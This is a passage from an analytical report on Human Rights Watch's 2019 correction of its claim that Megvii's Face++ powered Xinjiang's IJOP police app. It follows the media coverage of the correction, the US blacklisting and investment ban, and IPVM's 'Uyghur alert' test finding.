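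In the trade press, Biometric Update went further. The opening sentence of its article *Megvii cleared of supplying biometrics for Chinese surveillance app* said Megvii's technology was "not in fact used" in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The platform is the whole policing system, including its cameras and checkpoints, but Human Rights Watch had examined only the phone app. Biometric Update also wrote that the accusation in May had rested on Face++ code in the log-in function. Human Rights Watch did not mention the log-in function until it corrected the report, so this account makes the original claim look narrower than it was.

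Bloomberg accurately wrote that Human Rights Watch had "withdrawn an assertion", and added that the organisation stood by the thrust of its report. In the note on their ABC News story, Ordonez and Jung wrote that Human Rights Watch had said there was "no evidence" that Megvii technology was deployed in the app. This is close in substance but omits that the app did contain Face++ code.

### Stories that still carry the first claim

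Some outlets changed their original stories and others did not:

| Outlet | What it did with its original story |
|---|---|
| ABC News | Added a note on 6 June 2019 |
| Bloomberg | Rewrote the passages about Megvii in early June |
| Abacus | "Extensively reworked" the story, with a note dated 17 June |
| Biometric Update | Left it alone and published a separate story about the correction |
| BuzzFeed News | Left it alone |
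| Press Herald and Macau Daily Times | Left their copies of Bloomberg's early version alone |

In its rewritten version, which TechCentral reprinted, Bloomberg wrote that Human Rights Watch "found code in the app from Face++" on 2 May and later corrected its report to note that the code was inoperable. But Human Rights Watch had originally written that the app used Face++ to match faces, and the correction dropped that claim. Someone who reads only Bloomberg's new version would think that the organisation had just added a detail.

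Human Rights Watch also still has a copy of the uncorrected PDF on its server, with the original sentence about Face++ on page 21. A researcher who found it through a search engine could cite it without knowing about the correction. This is the easiest of the remaining problems to fix, and probably the most important, because the PDF looks like the authoritative version.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, has a copy of the summary of Human Rights Watch's report. The copy has no correction note, but the summary never mentioned Face++ or Megvii, so it didn't need one. The copy ends with a link to the full report, which has the correction at the bottom.

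These are all left over from May 2019. Later work that makes the claim is harder to find. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), for example, does not name Megvii when it describes the IJOP as linking identity cards to physical characteristics and looking for signs of social instability.

### Megvii's response and its AI principles

Megvii told Bloomberg that it appreciated the corrections and was "serious about the responsible use of AI technologies". On 8 July 2019, five weeks after the final correction, Megvii (2019) published six principles for its work: integrity, human oversight, technical robustness and security, fairness and diversity, accountability, and data and privacy protection.

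Megvii's firmest commitment, under integrity, is that "we do not weaponize our technologies". It does not define "weaponize", mention police customers or promise to turn any customer away. Under fairness, the company writes that developers should minimise bias and that AI should be available to people of every race. Those principles concern who can use a product and how well it works for them, so software that accurately picked out Uyghurs for the police would not obviously break them.

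On accountability, Megvii writes that AI systems should be auditable and that errors or harm should be acknowledged promptly once found. By that standard, Megvii should have disclosed who opened the Face++ account in the police app, but it has not.

In August, Megvii filed a prospectus for its planned Hong Kong share listing that included a code of AI ethics. The South China Morning Post's *AI firm Megvii still planning an IPO after being blacklisted* (2019) places this after the Human Rights Watch accusation, though that order does not prove the accusation prompted the code. The prospectus named Emmanuel Lagarrigue, an executive at Schneider Electric, as a member of the company's AI ethics committee. He told the surveillance trade publication IPVM that he had never joined, according to its *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020). Megvii had approached him in mid-2019, and he declined later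 that year, before the committee existed. The company may have hoped he would accept when it filed the prospectus, but it told investors he was a member when he was not.

### The export blacklist of October 2019

On 9 October 2019 the US Commerce Department added Megvii to its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covers 28 entities: Xinjiang's public security bureau, 18 of its local bureaus, the Xinjiang Police College and eight companies. Sending them goods or software covered by US export rules requires a licence. The Bureau reviews applications case by case for a few categories, such as some consumer and medical products that protect against chemical or biological agents, and presumes that it will refuse the rest.

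A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury makes these decisions. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. To add a company, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the company is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, which is a much lower standard than proof.

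The Bureau gave one reason for all 28, that they had been "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in China's campaign of repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It said the police bodies were "engaging in" activities contrary to US foreign policy and the companies were "enabling" them. The Bureau published no facts specific to Megvii and did not mention Human Rights Watch, the IJOP or Face++. The law firm Baker McKenzie thought this was the first time the Bureau had used the list against companies over human rights violations that did not otherwise involve goods under US export rules.

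The rule does not show whether the committee relied on the Human Rights Watch report. The members could have read it, and press reports that Washington was considering action against Megvii had appeared in May, before the correction. But the committee does not appear to have copied Human Rights Watch's list of companies. HBFEC and several of CETC's research institutes were already on the Entity List. Of the other companies that Human Rights Watch had originally singled out in its recommendations, the Bureau added Hikvision and Megvii but not Baidu, even though Baidu's maps do work in the police app. The committee could also have learned about Megvii from the New York Times, which, according to IPVM, had identified it in April 2019 as one of several companies offering software for recognising Uyghurs.

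Biometric Update had said in June that the correction could weaken the American case for sanctions, but the United States still put Megvii on the list.

### Megvii's objection and its revenue from Xinjiang

Megvii said it "strongly objects" to its US blacklisting, according to Reuters' *Goldman evaluating role in China’s Megvii IPO after US blacklist*. In a statement to Fortune (2019), it said there were "no grounds" for the listing and that it reflected "a misunderstanding of our company and our technology". In support, the company said projects in Xinjiang had brought in around 1 per cent of its revenue in 2018 and none in the first six months of 2019.

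The figures show that Xinjiang was a small part of Megvii's business, but Megvii could still have been important there, since a contract that is small for a large company can supply a whole city's police. Megvii did not say who the customers were, what they bought, or how it counted sales through other firms. If a contractor in Beijing bought Face++ software and installed it in Urumqi, Megvii might have recorded the revenue under Beijing.

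The corrected Human Rights Watch report contained no evidence that Megvii operated in Xinjiang. Four months later, in giving the 1 per cent figure, Megvii acknowledged that it had worked there in 2018, when the mass detentions were under way. It is still unknown whether any of that work was for public security. None of this contradicts the company's statement that it had no relationship with the IJOP.

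Megvii also used the correction in its defence. AVCJ, a publication about private equity in Asia, reported the company's argument that Human Rights Watch had retracted its accusation about Face++ and left it out of the revised report. The revised report does omit the accusation, but it still describes Face++. The retraction was also irrelevant to the blacklisting, because the Bureau had not cited the police app.

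Megvii expected the direct effect on its business to be "minimal". But its chief executive, Yin Qi, told staff in a letter on 14 October, which the South China Morning Post obtained, that the company could no longer directly buy American servers and graphics processors, and that there might be "some disturbance" to its listing plans. He called the human rights allegations "ungrounded" and said that the company and its lawyers were negotiating with the Commerce Department about alternatives to the ban. Megvii had been preparing for shortages since May. Goldman Sachs was reconsidering its part in the share sale.

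Yin's view proved more accurate. Schwartz (2020), in *Megvii fell nearly 28 per cent short on sales targets*, cited Bloomberg figures showing that revenue more than tripled in the first half of 2019 but grew by only 2.7 per cent in the second. The blacklisting is an obvious explanation for the slowdown but unlikely to be the only one, since it took effect more than three months into the second half. Megvii did pause business that year to discuss it with clients and suppliers, according to a story republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

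### The "Uyghur alert" test

The strongest public evidence about Megvii and Uyghurs is a test report unrelated to the police app. IPVM, working with the Washington Post, found the report on Huawei's European website and published it in December 2020. It was dated 8 January 2018 and marked confidential, but anyone could find it through Google. Huawei deleted it shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

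The two companies had tested whether Megvii's face recognition software worked properly with Huawei's servers, storage, network, cloud platform and cameras. The report lists dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's system and records whether each one worked. One of them, "Uyghur alert", passed. The software also passed a separate test of whether it could determine a person's ethnicity as part of its analysis of faces. The system ran on Nvidia graphics processors, the kind of American product that Megvii later had trouble buying.

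Huawei replied that this was "simply a test" that had "not seen real-world application", and that it supplied only general-purpose products. IPVM asked Huawei how it could be sure, but published no answer. Huawei later said that it did not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said, much as it had in May 2019, that its solutions "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups". It would not discuss the document on the record. China's foreign ministry called the report "purely slander".

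Megvii's reply is hard to believe. A function called "Uyghur alert" labels an ethnic group by definition, and Huawei's engineers recorded it as part of Megvii's software. Megvii could have said that the document was forged or that the engineers had misunderstood the function, but it said neither. Huawei's reply is easier to accept because Huawei could know that its own test had led to nothing, though it could not vouch for what Megvii sold to other customers.

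The document does not show that any police force used the alert. It names no place of deployment, and passing the test is weak evidence of how accurately the software told Uyghurs from other people. IPVM had separately identified a dozen police departments in China that used software to detect Uyghur faces, but it did not say that Megvii had supplied them. IPVM's conclusion that companies like Megvii are "deeply implicated" in repression therefore goes beyond what this document proves. The document does support the narrower but still serious finding that, by January 2018, Megvii had software with a built-in alarm for Uyghurs.

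This evidence does not support the original claim about the IJOP app. The test concerned software that analyses camera footage on large servers, while the Face++ code was unused and in the log-in function of a phone app. The correction also does not weaken IPVM's finding, which rests on a different document from a different source. The two cases are easy to confuse because both involve Megvii, Uyghurs and face recognition, and because the test took place within two months of the app version that Human Rights Watch examined.

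The US State Department cited the December 2020 press reports in its annual human rights report, according to an update from IPVM. The department said Huawei, Megvii and Hikvision had developed the alarm.

### The investment ban of December 2021

The U.S. government made its first specific public allegations against Megvii on 16 December 2021, in the Treasury's *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*. The Treasury prohibited Americans from buying or selling certain publicly traded securities connected with Megvii and seven other companies. It alleged that Megvii's subsidiary Beijing Kuangshi had created customised software for the surveillance of ethnic minorities, including a program that could recognise Uyghurs and send automated alarms to the authorities. It also said that Megvii had exported face recognition software to Thailand and Pakistan.

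The Treasury's description of the alarm closely resembles IPVM's finding, though the Treasury cited no source. It also called the software "customized", whereas the test report lists the alert among the basic functions. The Treasury may have had other evidence or may have used the word loosely.

In the same release, the Treasury accused Leon Technology of helping to build the IJOP, calling it "one of the key companies" behind the system. It made no such allegation against Megvii, though it clearly had the IJOP in mind and had every reason to mention a link to Megvii if it thought it could support one. This is some of the best evidence that the original accusation played no part in the later case against Megvii, at least by 2021.

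Megvii called the decision groundless, according to Yicai Global's *US Decision to Blacklist Megvii Is ‘Groundless,’ Won’t Affect Operations*. The company was not yet publicly listed, so the ban mattered mostly for its future. It planned to raise about 6 billion yuan ($930 million) through a share sale in Shanghai, and American investors could no longer take part. Yicai Global said the company might have to postpone the sale because its research spending was still causing losses.

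### Disagreement over what the correction settles

Megvii treats the correction as the end of the accusation. Biometric Update's word "cleared" and the headline on Dai's story imply nearly the same thing. There is a good case for this view, because Human Rights Watch was the only accuser, its only evidence was the code, and it withdrew the claim after looking at the code again, even though doing so somewhat hurt its reputation. It would be unfair to ask Megvii to prove that no version of the app ever used its software. Megvii can fairly say that nobody has any evidence for the original charge, that Face++ matched residents' faces for officers using this app. The Uyghur alert is a separate charge, which the correction does not address.

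Human Rights Watch holds that the correction does not change companies' wider responsibilities. It relies on the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which urge companies to find out how their activities affect human rights and to prevent or reduce harm. By that standard, Megvii cannot defend itself by saying it had no idea why its code was in a police app, because it should have been checking. That is a lot to ask where any developer can sign up for a service online, but it is reasonable where Megvii sold directly to police, which it advertised doing, or built an alert for one ethnic group. IPVM and the US government also hold Megvii responsible on grounds other than the app.

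FinanceAsia argues that the error hurt Megvii. The magazine wrote that by the time Human Rights Watch corrected the report, "the public relations damage was done" and some of Megvii's shareholders had faced public questions about their investment. The error was unfair to the company, since readers who saw the accusation in May may never have seen the correction. Financial harm is harder to find. Megvii's sales more than tripled in the half-year that included both the accusation and the correction, and growth stalled only in the half-year of the blacklisting. The damage would be much greater if the false claim had helped cause the blacklisting, but there is no evidence that it did.

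A related worry is that the mistake weakened sound reporting on Xinjiang. The clearest example of how this could happen is Megvii's defence in October 2019, when the company brought up the retraction and so invited readers to think that the blacklisting rested on the same mistake. The damage seems to have been limited, because Human Rights Watch did not have to withdraw any of its main findings about how the app works, and the US government added to its restrictions two years later.

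### Developments up to December 2026

In January 2024, the Pentagon added Megvii to its own list of companies it links to China's military. The export restrictions appear to remain in force, since SpyLedger, an online database of surveillance companies, lists Megvii's place on the Entity List as active.

Newer reporting on the suppliers of Chinese surveillance has turned to American companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, an Associated Press investigation found that US firms had "to a large degree designed and built" China's surveillance state and had enabled the mass detentions in Xinjiang. This broadens the question of who supplied the IJOP well beyond Face++, but adds nothing about the app's code.

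No known public study has yet examined any other version of the app. According to BuzzFeed News, the app disappeared from app stores in 2018, after Human Rights Watch had downloaded it. Anyone who wanted to check whether Face++ worked in an earlier version would need a copy saved before then.
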